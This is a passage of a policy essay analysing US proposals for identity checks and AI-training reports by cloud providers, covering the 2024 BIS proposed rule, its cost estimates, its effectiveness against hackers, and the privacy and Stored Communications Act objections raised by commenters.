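The scheme depends on the assumption that the customers who use the most compute are training the models that most need attention. In November 2026 Epoch AI still found that training with more compute, power and data had consistently led to better performance. The government has good reason to want to know when a company starts a training run several times larger than anyone else's.

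Compute is a less reliable guide to capability when models were trained at different times or by different methods. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains that better algorithms, data and training techniques let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also get some of their ability from the compute they use after training, so Epoch AI did not try to infer their training compute from their test scores.

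Officials would have reasons to move the threshold in both directions. As developers spend more, more models exceed 10²⁶ operations, so officials would have to raise the threshold to keep the number of checks small. But as methods improve, a given ability requires less compute, so they would have to lower it to keep covering models with that ability. If better methods halved the requirement every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only about 10²³ in ten years, which eight rented H100s could perform in a year.

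Egan and Heim wanted the threshold reviewed regularly, but reviewers would still have to decide what it is for. If the greatest danger comes from whichever model is most advanced, officials can keep raising the threshold and check perhaps a dozen companies. If the danger comes from a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, they would have to check more customers every year. Egan and Heim were mainly concerned with the most advanced models. They accepted that the scheme would miss some smaller ones, including existing models that raised concerns about biochemical weapons, and left those to other safeguards.

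To cover smaller customers, Egan and Heim proposed combining their scheme with one that President Trump had ordered in January 2021 as a defence against hackers. His order told the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers verify the identities of foreigners who opened accounts. The combined scheme would apply "light touch" checks to all cloud customers and a full investigation only to those above the threshold. The light checks would make it easier to connect the parts of a divided training run, but they would also apply to people who rent a single ordinary server to host a website, almost none of whom could train a large AI model.

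## The 2024 US proposed rule for cloud providers

On 29 January 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security published a proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), that resembled Egan and Heim's combined scheme but had only one level of identity check. It would require American IaaS providers to verify the identity of all their foreign customers. A foreign student renting one small server would face the same check as a foreign laboratory renting 20,000 AI chips. Providers would also have to tell the government when a foreigner used their machines to train certain large AI models.

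### Two executive orders with different aims

The law firm Blank Rome traced the proposal to executive orders by two presidents. President Trump signed the first, Executive Order 13984, on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. It was a response to foreign hackers, who can rent an American server under a false name, use it to steal data or attack critical infrastructure, and quickly move to another. By the time investigators serve a legal demand on the provider, the hacker may have destroyed the evidence. If the hacker rented the server through a foreign reseller, there may be no record of any name.

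In Executive Order 14110 on AI, issued on 30 October 2023, President Biden told the Commerce Department to require a report whenever a foreigner used an American cloud to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The order also extended the identity checks to people who rent American computing power from foreign resellers.

A compute threshold suits the second order but not Trump's. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, whereas a hacker may need only one cheap server, so a threshold would exempt almost all the people Trump's order was meant to catch. The proposal therefore limits only the training reports to large models and sets no threshold for the identity checks. This breadth makes the checks closer to the bank rules than to the narrow scheme AI safety researchers had asked for. When it announced the proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security compared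 the checks to know-your-customer rules in other industries, which help detect fraud, theft and the financing of terrorism.

Both orders rely on the 1977 emergency powers law that the Treasury used against Tornado Cash. Because that law concerns dealings in which foreigners have an interest, the proposal requires full identity checks only for foreign customers and owners. Providers therefore first have to work out who is foreign.

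### Which services count as infrastructure

The proposal defines IaaS much as Mell and Grance do, as resources on which the customer can run software "that is not predefined". The definition includes free trials, so a hacker could not avoid the check by moving from one trial to the next. It covers whole machines rented to one customer as well as virtual servers, where several customers share a machine.

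In its explanation of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security added some services that fit this definition less well, such as content delivery networks, which store copies of a website close to its visitors, and proxy services, which pass on a user's traffic so that websites receive the proxy's internet address instead of the user's. It also included services that look up the numerical address behind a domain name, but excluded domain name registration.

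The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents cloud, hosting and domain name companies, objected that customers cannot run their own software on most of these services. A virtual private network (VPN) user, for instance, gets an encrypted connection and a choice of server locations, but no machine to install software on. The objection seems right given the definition's wording. BIS understandably wanted to include proxies, since hackers use them to hide where they are, but nobody can train an AI model on one.

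The coalition also feared that providers would have to identify people who start a blog or store family photographs online. This fear is less convincing, because the definition refers to customers who normally control the operating system and applications. But the coalition quoted earlier comments by the Motion Picture Association, which represents film studios, arguing that web hosting and domain registration both counted. A provider that misread the definition could face a civil penalty of $250,000 for each violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was higher, so cautious companies might check more customers than the rule required.

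### How a start-up and a student would sign up

Suppose Larch, the start-up in the earlier example, is a Delaware company with two American founders in Oregon and a Canadian founder who lives in Toronto and owns 30 percent. Larch itself is a "U.S. person", because the term covers any company organised under American law. But the provider would also have to check Larch's beneficial owners, using the same 25 percent test as the banks. The Canadian is one of them and lives abroad, so the provider would have to collect and verify his details before opening the account.

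If he moved to Oregon, the rule would stop applying to Larch's account, because anyone in the United States counts as a US person, whatever their citizenship. If Larch had started with only American owners and later sold a quarter of its shares to an investor in London, it would have to tell its cloud provider about her.

Now suppose that Amina, a student in Nairobi, wants a free trial of a small server for a programming course. The provider would have to obtain:

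- her full legal name;
- her street address and the places from which she will use the server;
- how she pays, including any card number, bank account or cryptocurrency wallet address;
- her email address and telephone number;
- the internet addresses from which she uses or manages the account, with the date and time of each connection.

California's later SB 1047 had nearly the same list but applied it only above a compute threshold. Unlike a bank, the provider would not need Amina's date of birth or an identity document number. BIS left out national identification numbers because it thought that checking them would be unduly burdensome and that providers could verify people without them. The identification rule for banks, however, does not require a log of every visit to the account.

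The provider would then verify Amina's identity by checking documents, comparing her answers with other records, or both. Like a bank, it would need a "reasonable belief" that it knows who she is. The proposal generally calls for this check before the account opens, but a provider could let her use the account while verification continues, under terms such as restricted access or closer monitoring. The provider would keep her records for at least two years after she closes the account or last uses it, compared with five years after closure for a bank.

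An American citizen who sits next to Amina in class would avoid most of this, and so would Amina if she moved to Boston to study. But the provider can't tell a customer's citizenship or location from an online form without asking. In its explanation of the rule, BIS says that providers would collect the basic details from all applicants, including Americans. The proposed regulation requires the full list only from foreign customers and owners, but providers would have to use "reasonable due diligence" to establish the true identity of anyone who claims to be a US person. Either way, Americans would have to give some information to show that the rule does not apply to them.

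The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that providers would in practice have to verify everyone. It asked BIS to let them treat a customer as American if the customer connected from an American internet address, gave an American billing address, or certified that they were American. This would spare most Americans an intrusive check but make the rule very easy to evade, since a hacker in another country could tick a box or connect through an American VPN. The coalition also wanted to exempt services sold mainly to individuals and small businesses, which would include the kind of cheap server that hackers tend to rent.

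### Foreign resellers

A company in Frankfurt might rent servers from an American provider and rent them out to customers across Europe. The proposal would require the American provider to make sure that this reseller ran its own customer identification program to the same standard. If BIS asked for a copy of the program, the provider would have ten days to produce it. If the provider found that the reseller was not following the program, it would have to take steps to close the account. If the provider knew that the reseller still had not fixed the problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

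A shop-owner in Lyon might therefore have to identify herself to a German company under an American rule. American resellers would count as providers, though they could adopt their supplier's program. Several companies had argued that including foreign subsidiaries of American providers would go beyond Trump's order, and BIS made clear that such subsidiaries would not count as US providers.

When American banks rely on another bank's identity checks, that bank has a federal supervisor. The company in Frankfurt does not, so the American provider would have to do much of the supervision itself. The provider could face penalties if it kept supplying a reseller that lacked a proper identity-check program.

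The Internet Infrastructure Coalition worried that resellers would have to hand over their customer lists, which are commercially valuable, to the companies that supply them. The proposed rule does not clearly require this. On the annual forms, resellers would mainly give numbers and descriptions, such as how many customers they have and how many foreign accounts they have failed to verify. But a reseller would have to name customers to its supplier when it reported AI training.

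### Reports of AI training

Section 7.308 of the proposal would require a provider to report to BIS within 15 days of a transaction that "results or could result" in a foreigner training a covered model, or within 15 days of learning that such a transaction had taken place. A foreign reseller would have 15 days to report to its American supplier, which would have to pass the report on to BIS within 30 days of the transaction.

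The report would include the same personal and payment details as the identity check, plus the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, and the type of AI chip. The provider would also have to describe how the customer protects the finished model from theft, and describe any security breaches in the past four years that exposed the model or its code.

The proposal gives several examples of when this duty would apply. An American company that invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in cloud credits would have to report if it has reason to believe the developer will use the credits to train a covered model. An American company that trains a model on a foreign client's behalf would also have to report. A job that did not need a report at the start could need one partway through if the model turns out to be more capable than either side expected.

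American developers with only American owners would be exempt, however large their models. It is unclear whether Larch's training would have to be reported. The duty covers training "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person", and Larch is not a foreign person, but the report form has a field for a customer's foreign owner. Either way, the reports would do little to address Heim and colleagues' concern that an American company could also train a dangerous model.

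BIS defined covered models partly by what they could do, such as find weaknesses in software, write deceptive messages or produce disinformation, and did not set a minimum size. Most chatbots can do at least some of this. BIS planned to publish more precise technical conditions later, which might include an amount of compute, and to update them as the technology changed. It planned to issue them as "interpretive rules", which an agency can adopt without asking for public comment.

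The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that this would be unlawful, because technical conditions that decided who had to report would be more than an interpretation. Whether or not the courts would have agreed, there was a strong practical complaint that companies could not sensibly comment on the burden without knowing the threshold. Providers would have had almost nothing to report in early 2024 at 10²⁶ operations, the figure in Biden's order, but could have had to report on hundreds of models at 10²³.

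The coalition also said that providers cannot know when customers are training a model. That claim is too strong for the largest training runs, which a provider can usually recognise from the order and the pattern of use. But the provider may well not know how the customer guards its files. BIS estimated that a report would take 20 minutes on average, which seems optimistic for a form that covers another company's security breaches over four years.

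### What the government would learn

The government would not automatically receive the names of ordinary customers. Amina's file would stay with the provider unless an investigator obtained it. Each year, the provider would certify that its program met the rules and report how many customers it had, who its foreign resellers were, and how many foreign accounts it had been unable to verify. It would also describe the tools it used to detect hacking and AI training. Banks, by contrast, send the government millions of reports about named customers. But BIS asked whether providers should have to report warning signs of hacking, so a final rule could have moved closer to the banking model.

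The proposal would also let the Commerce Secretary impose "special measures", which resemble the Treasury's powers under section 311. The wording is similar too, with a heading in the proposed text that refers to foreigners "of primary malicious cyber-enabled activity concern". The Secretary could bar American providers from serving a particular foreigner who repeatedly used their servers for hacking, or who supplied servers to hackers. The Secretary could also restrict accounts for everyone in a country where a significant number of people did either. If that country were Kenya, Amina could lose her server because of what others there had done, even though she had passed the identity check.

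To use this power, the Secretary would have to consult other departments, consider the harm to legitimate business, and publish the reasons. A measure would expire after a year unless the Secretary extended it. The proposed regulation would give providers 180 days before they had to act, although BIS's explanation mentions only 30. A 180-day delay would give honest customers time to move their work elsewhere, but it would also give enough time to hackers who change servers within days.

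### The cost estimate

BIS estimated that between 25 and 1,837 firms would have to comply. The lower figure covers a core group of cloud providers. The higher one adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers in the census data, though BIS acknowledged that most of them probably do not sell cloud services. For each new account, an operations manager would spend about 20 minutes collecting and verifying the customer's details, at a cost of about $39, based on $118 an hour including benefits and overheads. BIS put the total cost of the rule at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year.

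These totals depend on BIS's assumption that each firm would open between 100 and 1,000 accounts a year that needed checking. BIS gave no evidence for this range. A thousand accounts a year is fewer than three a day, which might be realistic for a small reseller. It is hard to believe for the four large companies that BIS says dominate the market, which sell to customers worldwide through their websites. The low estimate is even harder to believe, because it is based on 20 firms each opening 100 such accounts, or only 2,000 for the whole industry.

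If one large provider opened 100,000 accounts for foreigners in a year, the checks would take about 33,000 hours, the work of 16 full-time employees, and cost $3.9 million, which a large cloud company could afford. BIS's upper total is more reasonable than its figure for each firm, because 1,837 firms opening 1,000 accounts each would open 1.8 million altogether. BIS probably assigned too few customers to the big providers and too many to small resellers, and these errors partly cancel out in the total.

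They would not cancel out if the rule covered VPNs. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited an article with an estimate of 1.6 billion VPN users. Many of them use foreign companies or already have accounts, so not all would be new customers for American firms. But if 1 percent of the 1.6 billion opened an account with an American provider each year, the checks would cost about $620 million, more than three times BIS's highest estimate for the entire rule. The cost therefore depends more on which services count as infrastructure than on whether a check takes 20 minutes.

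The coalition thought the other figures were also too low. It pointed to a census category for hosting and data processing with more than 17,000 firms, though that category probably includes many that rent out no infrastructure. It also cited a 2022 survey in which global banks said that a customer review took 31 to 210 days and cost $500 to $4,500. Opening an ordinary current account takes less than 31 days, so these were probably reviews of complicated corporate clients. The survey may be a fair guide to the cost of tracing the owners of a large foreign company, but it is little help in estimating the cost of checking Amina's passport.

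BIS assumed that an operations manager could develop a customer identification program in 80 hours, at a cost of $9,440. One of the coalition's members estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and could spend more than $1 million. Many providers ask new customers for little more than an email address and a way to pay, so they would have to rebuild their sign-up process and store identity records securely. The higher estimate comes from a company with an interest in avoiding the rule, but BIS seems to have counted the cost of writing up the program and left out most of the software needed to run it.

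BIS estimated that firms would spend slightly more each year updating their written programs than checking customers. It left out the costs to foreign resellers because they would fall on foreign companies, and it had no figures on how many resellers there were. It also did not put a value on the rule's benefits, saying only that cyberattacks are very costly. The analysis therefore could not show whether the rule was worth its cost.

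### Whether identity checks would stop hackers

Even a cheap check would be wasteful if hackers could easily avoid it. Eleven trade associations, including CCIA (2024) and the US Chamber of Commerce, wrote in a joint letter that people who rent servers to commit crimes are unlikely to give their real names, and that a duty to produce identification would not deter them. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, agreed in *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Regulation* (2024). It expected hackers to recruit Americans to open accounts for them, or to invent American identities and sign up from American internet addresses. It thought the checks would be a "mere inconvenience" to skilled hackers working for foreign states.

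Checking foreigners more closely than Americans makes this problem worse, because it gives hackers a reason to pretend to be American. Banks, by contrast, have to identify all new account holders, so claiming a false nationality does not by itself let anyone avoid the check. BIS could have removed the incentive to lie by making providers verify Americans too, but the rule would then have affected many more people and been harder to justify under a law about foreign threats.

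Both the Internet Infrastructure Coalition and the trade associations relied on a September 2023 report by the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which advises the president. As the coalition quotes it, the committee concluded that identity checks "would be unlikely to decrease" the abuse of American infrastructure by foreign hackers. Hackers could use stolen identities or move to uncooperative providers abroad, and the demand for false identities would encourage more identity fraud.

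The committee's view deserves some weight, but it was based on little data. The committee acknowledged in its report that it had not been briefed on any rigorous study of policies that try to distinguish foreign abusers from domestic ones. It also considered a version of the checks that included national identification information, an element BIS later dropped. The evidence that the checks would fail was mainly informed judgement, though there was no good evidence that they would work.

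The critics also focused on deterrence, while part of BIS's purpose was to help investigators trace people after an attack. Records can help with this even when the customer's name is false. If a hacker pays for two servers with the same cryptocurrency wallet, or manages both from the same internet address, an investigator can link them. Many providers already have some of this information, so the rule would probably add the most at resellers that currently keep no records. It would also probably help more in tracing careless criminals than the state hackers the Institute for Security and Technology had in mind.

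Companies also expected to lose business. Foreign customers might prefer a provider in their own country that did not ask for identification, and the joint letter suggested that some would suspect American companies of collecting their details for the police. The letter also raised objections about the Stored Communications Act, a US privacy law, and the retention of personal data. It asked the Commerce Department to separate the training reports from the rest of the rule and consider limiting them to "countries of concern". This would have exempted customers in allied countries, but the government would have learned less about who was training large models. Egan and Heim had wanted warning of sudden advances wherever they occurred.

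### The exemption for preventing abuse

Under the proposal, a provider could apply for an exemption from the identity checks if it set up an "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program", a system for detecting hackers by their behavior and stopping them. The company would list warning signs, such as unusual activity on an account or a report from a victim. When it found one, it could contact the customer, watch the account more closely, suspend it or notify the police. Senior managers would oversee the program. When deciding whether to grant an exemption, the Commerce Secretary would consider whether the company voluntarily helped criminal investigations and whether it shared information with other providers through a consortium.

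The Institute for Security and Technology wanted this to become the normal route, with identity checks as the fallback. A hacker can pass a sign-up check by buying a false identity once, but has to avoid detection for as long as the attack lasts. If one provider in a consortium notices a new method of attack, the others can look for it too. The institute hoped providers in friendly countries might eventually join, leaving hackers with fewer places to go. It had studied the idea with the Cyber Threat Alliance, one of the associations behind the joint letter, and consulted companies during the study, so its views were not entirely independent of the industry's.

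The institute asked for three changes. First, providers would have one year to set up identity checks after BIS issued a final rule, and the institute wanted BIS to pause that deadline while a company made a genuine attempt to qualify for the exemption. Second, it wanted BIS to publish the minimum contents of an acceptable program. Third, it proposed that companies get a reasonable chance to fix any problems before losing an exemption, because the Secretary could cancel one at any time and a company with no identity checks in place would immediately be breaking the law.

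These changes are sensible, and without them few companies would have had much reason to choose the exemption. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition also pointed out that a provider can notice suspicious identity information, one of the suggested warning signs, only if it has asked for identity information.

The exemption would also change what customers reveal. It would relax the collection and verification of names, which are know-your-customer duties in banking, and put more weight on monitoring, which is another. Amina might not have to show anyone a passport, but her provider would watch her account for odd behaviour and might share what it learned with competitors. BIS encouraged providers to use methods that hide individual identities when they share data, but required this only "as feasible". A customer who mainly wants to keep her name private would be better off with the exemption,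 but one who dislikes being watched might prefer the identity check.

A provider exempt from verifying its foreign customers would still have to name any who trained a covered model, and would probably have to identify them properly at that point. This would be fairly close to what Egan and Heim had wanted, with little checking of most customers and a detailed report on a few large ones.

### What became of the proposal

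Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and the Biden administration left office without issuing a final rule. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, Executive Order 14110, but his own 2021 order, Executive Order 13984, remained in effect. A notice in the Federal Register (2026), dated 24 March, extended the national emergency over foreign cyberattacks and listed Executive Order 13984 among the steps presidents had taken to deal with it. It also noted that Executive Order 14110 had been revoked.

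The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies. No final rule or formal withdrawal has come to light since. The proposal was probably still pending in December 2026, though this is unconfirmed.

The revocation of Biden's order removed the basis for the training reports, the part of the proposal that AI safety researchers cared about most. The government would need a new order or some other legal authority to require them. The identity checks came mainly from Trump's order, and the Commerce Department could still try to finalize them. If it finalized only the checks, providers would have to identify Amina when she rented a server for her course, but would not have to tell the government if a foreign laboratory used their chips to train a very large model.

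## Privacy objections to the cloud rule and the replies

The training reports in BIS's 2024 proposal would have given the government the details of named customers. The identity checks would have affected far more people but mostly left their details with the provider. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a civil liberties group, objected to both, although it supported the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American servers. Its comment lists Gregory Nojeim as the contact. He had campaigned against the 1998 "Know Your Customer" proposal for banks when he worked at the ACLU.

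Cloud companies had opposed the idea for longer. The Record's *Tech industry leaders and White House clash over plan* reported that executives at Amazon and other companies were already protesting in 2023, when the White House put identity checks into its National Cybersecurity Strategy. The companies also raised privacy in their comments on the 2024 rule, but they had a commercial reason to oppose it too.

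### The Stored Communications Act

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986 to protect information that people leave with online services. Its text in the U.S. Code, *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*, bars a company that offers a "remote computing service" to the public from knowingly giving a government agency a record about a customer, with some listed exceptions. The Act defines such a service as providing the public with "computer storage or processing services", which fairly describes what most cloud companies do.

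Salgado and Litt (2024), in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, argued that the training reports therefore appeared to be illegal. Salgado had managed Google's dealings with law enforcement for 13 years, and Litt had been the top lawyer for the US director of national intelligence, so neither was a habitual opponent of government investigators. Their argument runs as follows:

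1. An IaaS provider normally offers a remote computing service.
2. The Act forbids it to give the government a customer's records without legal process, such as a subpoena, unless an exception applies.
3. The proposal would make it send the government a customer's name, address and payment details within 15 days of learning about certain training runs, without any legal process.
4. A regulation or executive order cannot override an act of Congress.

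The legal process required depends on the information. According to the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, a subpoena is enough to get a customer's means of payment or temporary network address. BSA (2024), a software industry group whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, pointed out that other records require a court order and the content of communications requires a warrant. It thought the details of a training run would require one or the other. For the number of operations, a court order seems more likely, because the provider measures that itself and does not have to read anything the customer wrote. If so, a single court order could have covered everything on BIS's form, since the Act also lets the government use one to get the basic customer details, but BIS would have had to go to a judge first.

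The exceptions don't help much. One covers emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury, a danger that would be hard to claim for every large training run. Another allows disclosure with the customer's "lawful consent". A provider could write consent into its terms of service and turn away anyone who refused. CDT says this exception does not apply, and a court might well agree, since customers would be consenting only because a government rule left them no choice.

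The government's best reply would rely on the 1977 emergency powers law behind the proposal. The law's *Presidential authorities* section in the U.S. Code lets the president require "any person" to supply complete information about a covered transaction, "in the form of reports or otherwise". It also protects anyone who complies in good faith from liability. A government lawyer could argue that Congress meant these reports to override ordinary duties of secrecy, and that no customer could sue a provider for sending one.

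This reply has some force, but the protection from liability only helps a provider that has already obeyed. It doesn't settle whether BIS can issue such a rule, and a trade association could ask a court to strike the rule down before anyone sent a report. Salgado and Litt also rely on the standard principle that a later, more specific law prevails over an earlier, more general one. They add that Congress could have made an exception for emergencies declared by the president but did not. Their argument is probably stronger, though no court has ruled on it. They also noted that BIS had not mentioned the conflict in its proposal, which suggests an oversight more than a considered legal position.

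The Right to Financial Privacy Act has an exception that lets banks make reports required by other federal laws. The Stored Communications Act has no such exception for cloud providers, so cloud customers have a legal protection that bank customers lack, at least until Congress adds a similar exception.

To get around this problem, BSA suggested that foreign customers notify the US government themselves when they used more than a set amount of compute. The provider would only check that they had done so. This would probably be lawful, because the Act restricts what providers disclose, not what customers disclose about themselves. But the government would have only the customer's account of the training run. One of the main reasons Heim and colleagues' plan involved cloud providers was that they would have an independent record. Investigators could still get that record through legal process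 if they had reason to doubt the customer.

The Consumer Choice Center, a consumer group, claimed in *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) that the rule would violate the Fourth Amendment by requiring providers to notify the police about customers without a court order. This overstates the rule, under which notifying the police is usually one of several optional responses to suspected hacking. The constitutional claim is also weak after *Miller*, which left people with almost no Fourth Amendment interest in records that a business holds about them. Most foreigners living abroad cannot invoke the amendment at all.

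Other groups repeated the statutory argument, including USCBC (2024), which represents American companies that do business with China. President Trump then revoked Biden's AI order, which removed the basis for the training reports, so the dispute ended without a decision. It would return if a later government revived the reports. The identity checks are legally safer, because CDT accepted that collecting and keeping customers' details would not break the Act.

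### Proof of being American

A provider cannot apply a rule for foreigners until it knows who is foreign. CDT thought that only a US passport, a green card and possibly a birth certificate could establish this. It ruled out driver's licences because foreign visitors can get them. It also expected many providers to keep copies of Americans' documents in case an inspector asked how they had decided.

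CDT's list is too short because it assumes that a "U.S. person" is either a citizen or a permanent resident, while the proposed definition also includes anyone located in the United States. For most people living there, a driver's licence and a local billing address would be reasonable evidence, and the provider might not need a document at all. CDT's argument is much stronger for Americans abroad. An American reporter living in Istanbul could not rely on her location, so she would have to prove her citizenship, probably with a passport.

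Providers might still ask for more information than they need. BSA expected that they would have to examine documents in many languages and look up the owners of every corporate customer, including well-known public companies. The proposal also included criminal penalties of up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. These would mainly apply to people who broke the rule deliberately, but a cautious legal department would probably still ask for extra documents rather than risk missing one.

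The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied that providers would have to verify only foreign customers and owners. It also asked whether providers should have to delete data securely once they had established that only Americans owned and could use an account. CDT wanted a similar rule, with a published list of acceptable evidence and a duty to destroy the documents promptly. These changes would solve most of the problem of stored copies. Americans would still have to give some information to open an account, but this would intrude much less than the permanent file the consumer group feared.

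The proposal omits national identity numbers, but this concession is less valuable than it seems. A provider that checked a foreign customer's passport would have to keep a copy or a description of it, and a copy would include the passport number.

### Records that last at least two years

In May 2025 Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange, announced that criminals had bribed some of its overseas customer support workers to copy customer files. The breach affected about 69,000 people. The files included home addresses and images of passports and driver's licences, which exchanges collect to comply with identity rules. The criminals wanted to impersonate Coinbase and trick customers into handing over money. They also demanded $20 million from the company, which refused to pay. That October the chat service Discord said that a breach at a customer service contractor might have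 exposed photographs of identity documents from about 70,000 users, who had submitted them in disputes about their age.

CDT warned that the cloud rule would create similar targets, which would attract some of the same hackers the rule was supposed to stop. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies, human rights groups and academics, also expected attacks on these "troves of customer data" in its *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024).

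Cloud providers told the Bureau of Industry and Security that they normally ask for an email address and a method of payment. The proposal would add a street address, a verified identity and a log of connections. It would also require safeguards, such as encryption, and limit access to employees who need the records for their work.

These safeguards would stop some thefts, but not one like Coinbase's, where the bribed workers had access to customer files as part of their jobs. Keeping less data would protect customers better. Since the proposal accepts a description of a document, a provider could note that it had checked a Kenyan passport on 3 May and then delete the image. A thief could do very little with such a note. BIS could have made this the standard method without weakening the identity check, so it is fair to criticize the rule for not doing so.

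The log of connections is harder to defend, because the provider would have to keep it for at least two years after the customer closed or last used the account. If Amina, the student in Nairobi, kept her server for five years, the earliest entries would be seven years old before the provider could delete them. The log might show when she was at home, at university or travelling.

BSA proposed a 90-day limit. It cited guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is also part of the Commerce Department, that organisations should keep personal information only as long as necessary. But 90 days is too short for some investigations. In 2020, Russian hackers spent months distributing malicious code through software from the company SolarWinds before anyone discovered it in December. If hackers like these abandoned a rented server in June, a provider with a 90-day limit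 could delete the evidence in September.

Investigators can already tell a provider to preserve one person's data while they seek a court order. This affects far fewer people than keeping everyone's records, but it only works if investigators identify the account in time. The ACLU objects to this too, and describes a case in which investigators waited nine months before following up with a warrant. A reasonable compromise might be to keep the customer's name and payment details for two years and most of the log for a much shorter time. Investigators would lose some ability to connect old accounts by their internet addresses, and preserving that ability was one of the better arguments for the rule.

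CDT argued that the retention period conflicts with the European Union's data protection law, which often requires companies to delete personal data they are not using. BIS had already said that its requirements would either cover unprotected information or fall within an exemption. That seems too confident. European law lets companies process data to meet a legal duty, but the duty must come from EU or member state law, so an American rule would not be enough by itself. In their joint letter, CCIA and ten other trade associations warned that the rule could also strain the agreement that lets companies transfer personal data from Europe to the United States.

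### Anonymous servers for journalists and dissidents

CDT warned that the identity records could harm journalists and dissidents in particular, and the Global Network Initiative feared for civil society groups around the world. Suppose an editor in Cairo wants to run a website for leaked documents. If she uses a ready-made blogging service, the rule probably would not apply to her, since she could not install her own software. But the company that runs the service can remove her site or change its terms. If she rents a server for more control, she would have to identify herself.

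A defender of the rule could say that the editor's name would stay with the provider, and that the US government would need legal process to get it. This is a good reply if she mainly fears the US government, but she may fear her own more. The rule would also apply to foreign resellers, so if she rented from an Egyptian one, it would have to collect her name and address, and the Egyptian police could then demand them. BIS's proposal limits third-party access to the records but allows any lawful access, so it offers little protection where the law itself is repressive.

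Many people in her position already identify themselves to the provider when they pay by card. The rule would most affect those who use a false name and pay in cryptocurrency. The provider would have to record a customer's wallet address with her real name, and anyone who obtained both could look up her other payments on the public ledger. The commenters gave no figures on how many journalists or dissidents rent servers this way, so the harm could be serious for individuals but rare.

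A high compute threshold would avoid nearly all of this, since no editor needs tens of thousands of chips to run a website. Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, supported customer checks "above some threshold of computation usage" (Baksh, 2023, *Lawmakers Hear Support for Expanding Authority to Control China's Access to AI*). BSA recommended a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for the training reports. But a threshold cannot protect the editor from Trump's order, which targets hackers, because hackers need no more computing power than she does. NetChoice (2024), a trade association of online businesses, proposed limiting the checks to high-risk customers and activities. That might exempt her, unless running a site for leaked documents were treated as a sign of risk.

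A threshold high enough to exempt private individuals would also exempt some of the Chinese customers that supporters of identity checks worry about. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, a spring 2026 article by a CNAS visiting fellow in *Issues in Science and Technology*, gives the example of Shenzhen University, which gained access to advanced Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. Reuters, which found the case in Chinese procurement documents, reported in 2024 that the university paid 200,000 yuan, about $28,000. Even at $2 per chip-hour, this would buy only 14,000 chip-hours, about one five-thousandth of what a training run of 10²⁶ operations needs.

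### New uses for identity records

Executive Order 14406, which adapted banks' customer checks to immigration policy, makes it easier to believe that officials would also find new uses for cloud records. Immigration officers could take an interest in a foreign passport in a provider's files, and tax inspectors in a list of the servers someone rents. The 2024 proposal did not limit investigators to hacking cases. It barred providers from sharing the records with outsiders, but with a broad exception for any sharing that the proposal or other law allowed.

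Private companies would also be interested in the records. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted that many commenters on an earlier version wanted US law enforcement to have easier access to data about domain name owners. The Motion Picture Association had argued that web hosting should count as infrastructure, and verified names would help film studios find people who distribute pirated films. The Stored Communications Act offers little protection because, as BSA points out, it lets providers disclose customer records other than content to anyone outside government. The proposal's limit on sharing would be somewhat stricter than the Act's.

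The exemption for companies with good anti-hacking programs could encourage more voluntary disclosure, because it would depend partly on how far a company cooperated with criminal investigations. The Consumer Choice Center thought this would tempt companies to give the police more than the law required. BIS replies that any cooperation would have to be consistent with other laws. That rules out the most obvious abuses, but a company that wanted an exemption would still have a reason to interpret its legal duties to customers narrowly.

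The rule never took effect, so nobody has misused records collected under it. The objection is a prediction, though the experience of banks makes it credible. Congress could reduce the risk by limiting the records to investigations of hacking, but a later Congress could remove the limit. Deleting the records early is more reliable, because officials cannot find new uses for deleted records.

### Whether bank reporting is surveillance

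The fellow writing in Issues in Science and Technology also answered critics who compare identity checks to surveillance, arguing that the government would learn who rented computing power but would not see the private content of their work. Providers, in this view, would only be formalising what they already do with some customers. The fellow added that banks collect customers' details and flag suspicious activity "without these requirements constituting surveillance of customers' finances".

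The point about content is correct for identity checks, but it doesn't address most of the privacy comments, which were about names, addresses and connection logs. The point about existing practice is true mainly of large customers, who usually have to negotiate with a sales team, and much less true of someone who rents a small server with an email address and a prepaid card.

The claim about banks is wrong if surveillance has its ordinary meaning of watching people systematically to detect wrongdoing. Banks have to do this to every account holder and report their suspicions in secret. In the 2023 fiscal year, FinCEN received roughly 70,000 suspicious activity and cash reports a day. Congress has worried about the volume too. In a law reproduced by govinfo, it told the Treasury to reduce the number of cash reports and stop collecting details of little or no value.

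The fellow might reply that the government never sees most payments. This is true, and it is an important difference from a system in which officials could look through everyone's spending. Records of a teacher's salary and grocery bills normally stay at the bank. But the government still requires the bank to monitor them, so the rules delegate the surveillance without ending it.

The comparison also makes the fellow's proposal sound more intrusive than it needs to be. A cloud provider that verified a customer once and did not monitor the account afterwards would do much less than a bank does. But the fellow also wanted providers to share customers' verified details with the government, which the identity checks in the 2024 proposal did not require. Providers that did this routinely would again risk breaking the Stored Communications Act.

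### An anonymous credential for a cloud customer

BIS asked whether companies had privacy-enhancing technologies that could verify customers' identities. An obvious candidate is anonymous credentials, which Chaum designed to let people prove one fact about themselves and hide the rest.

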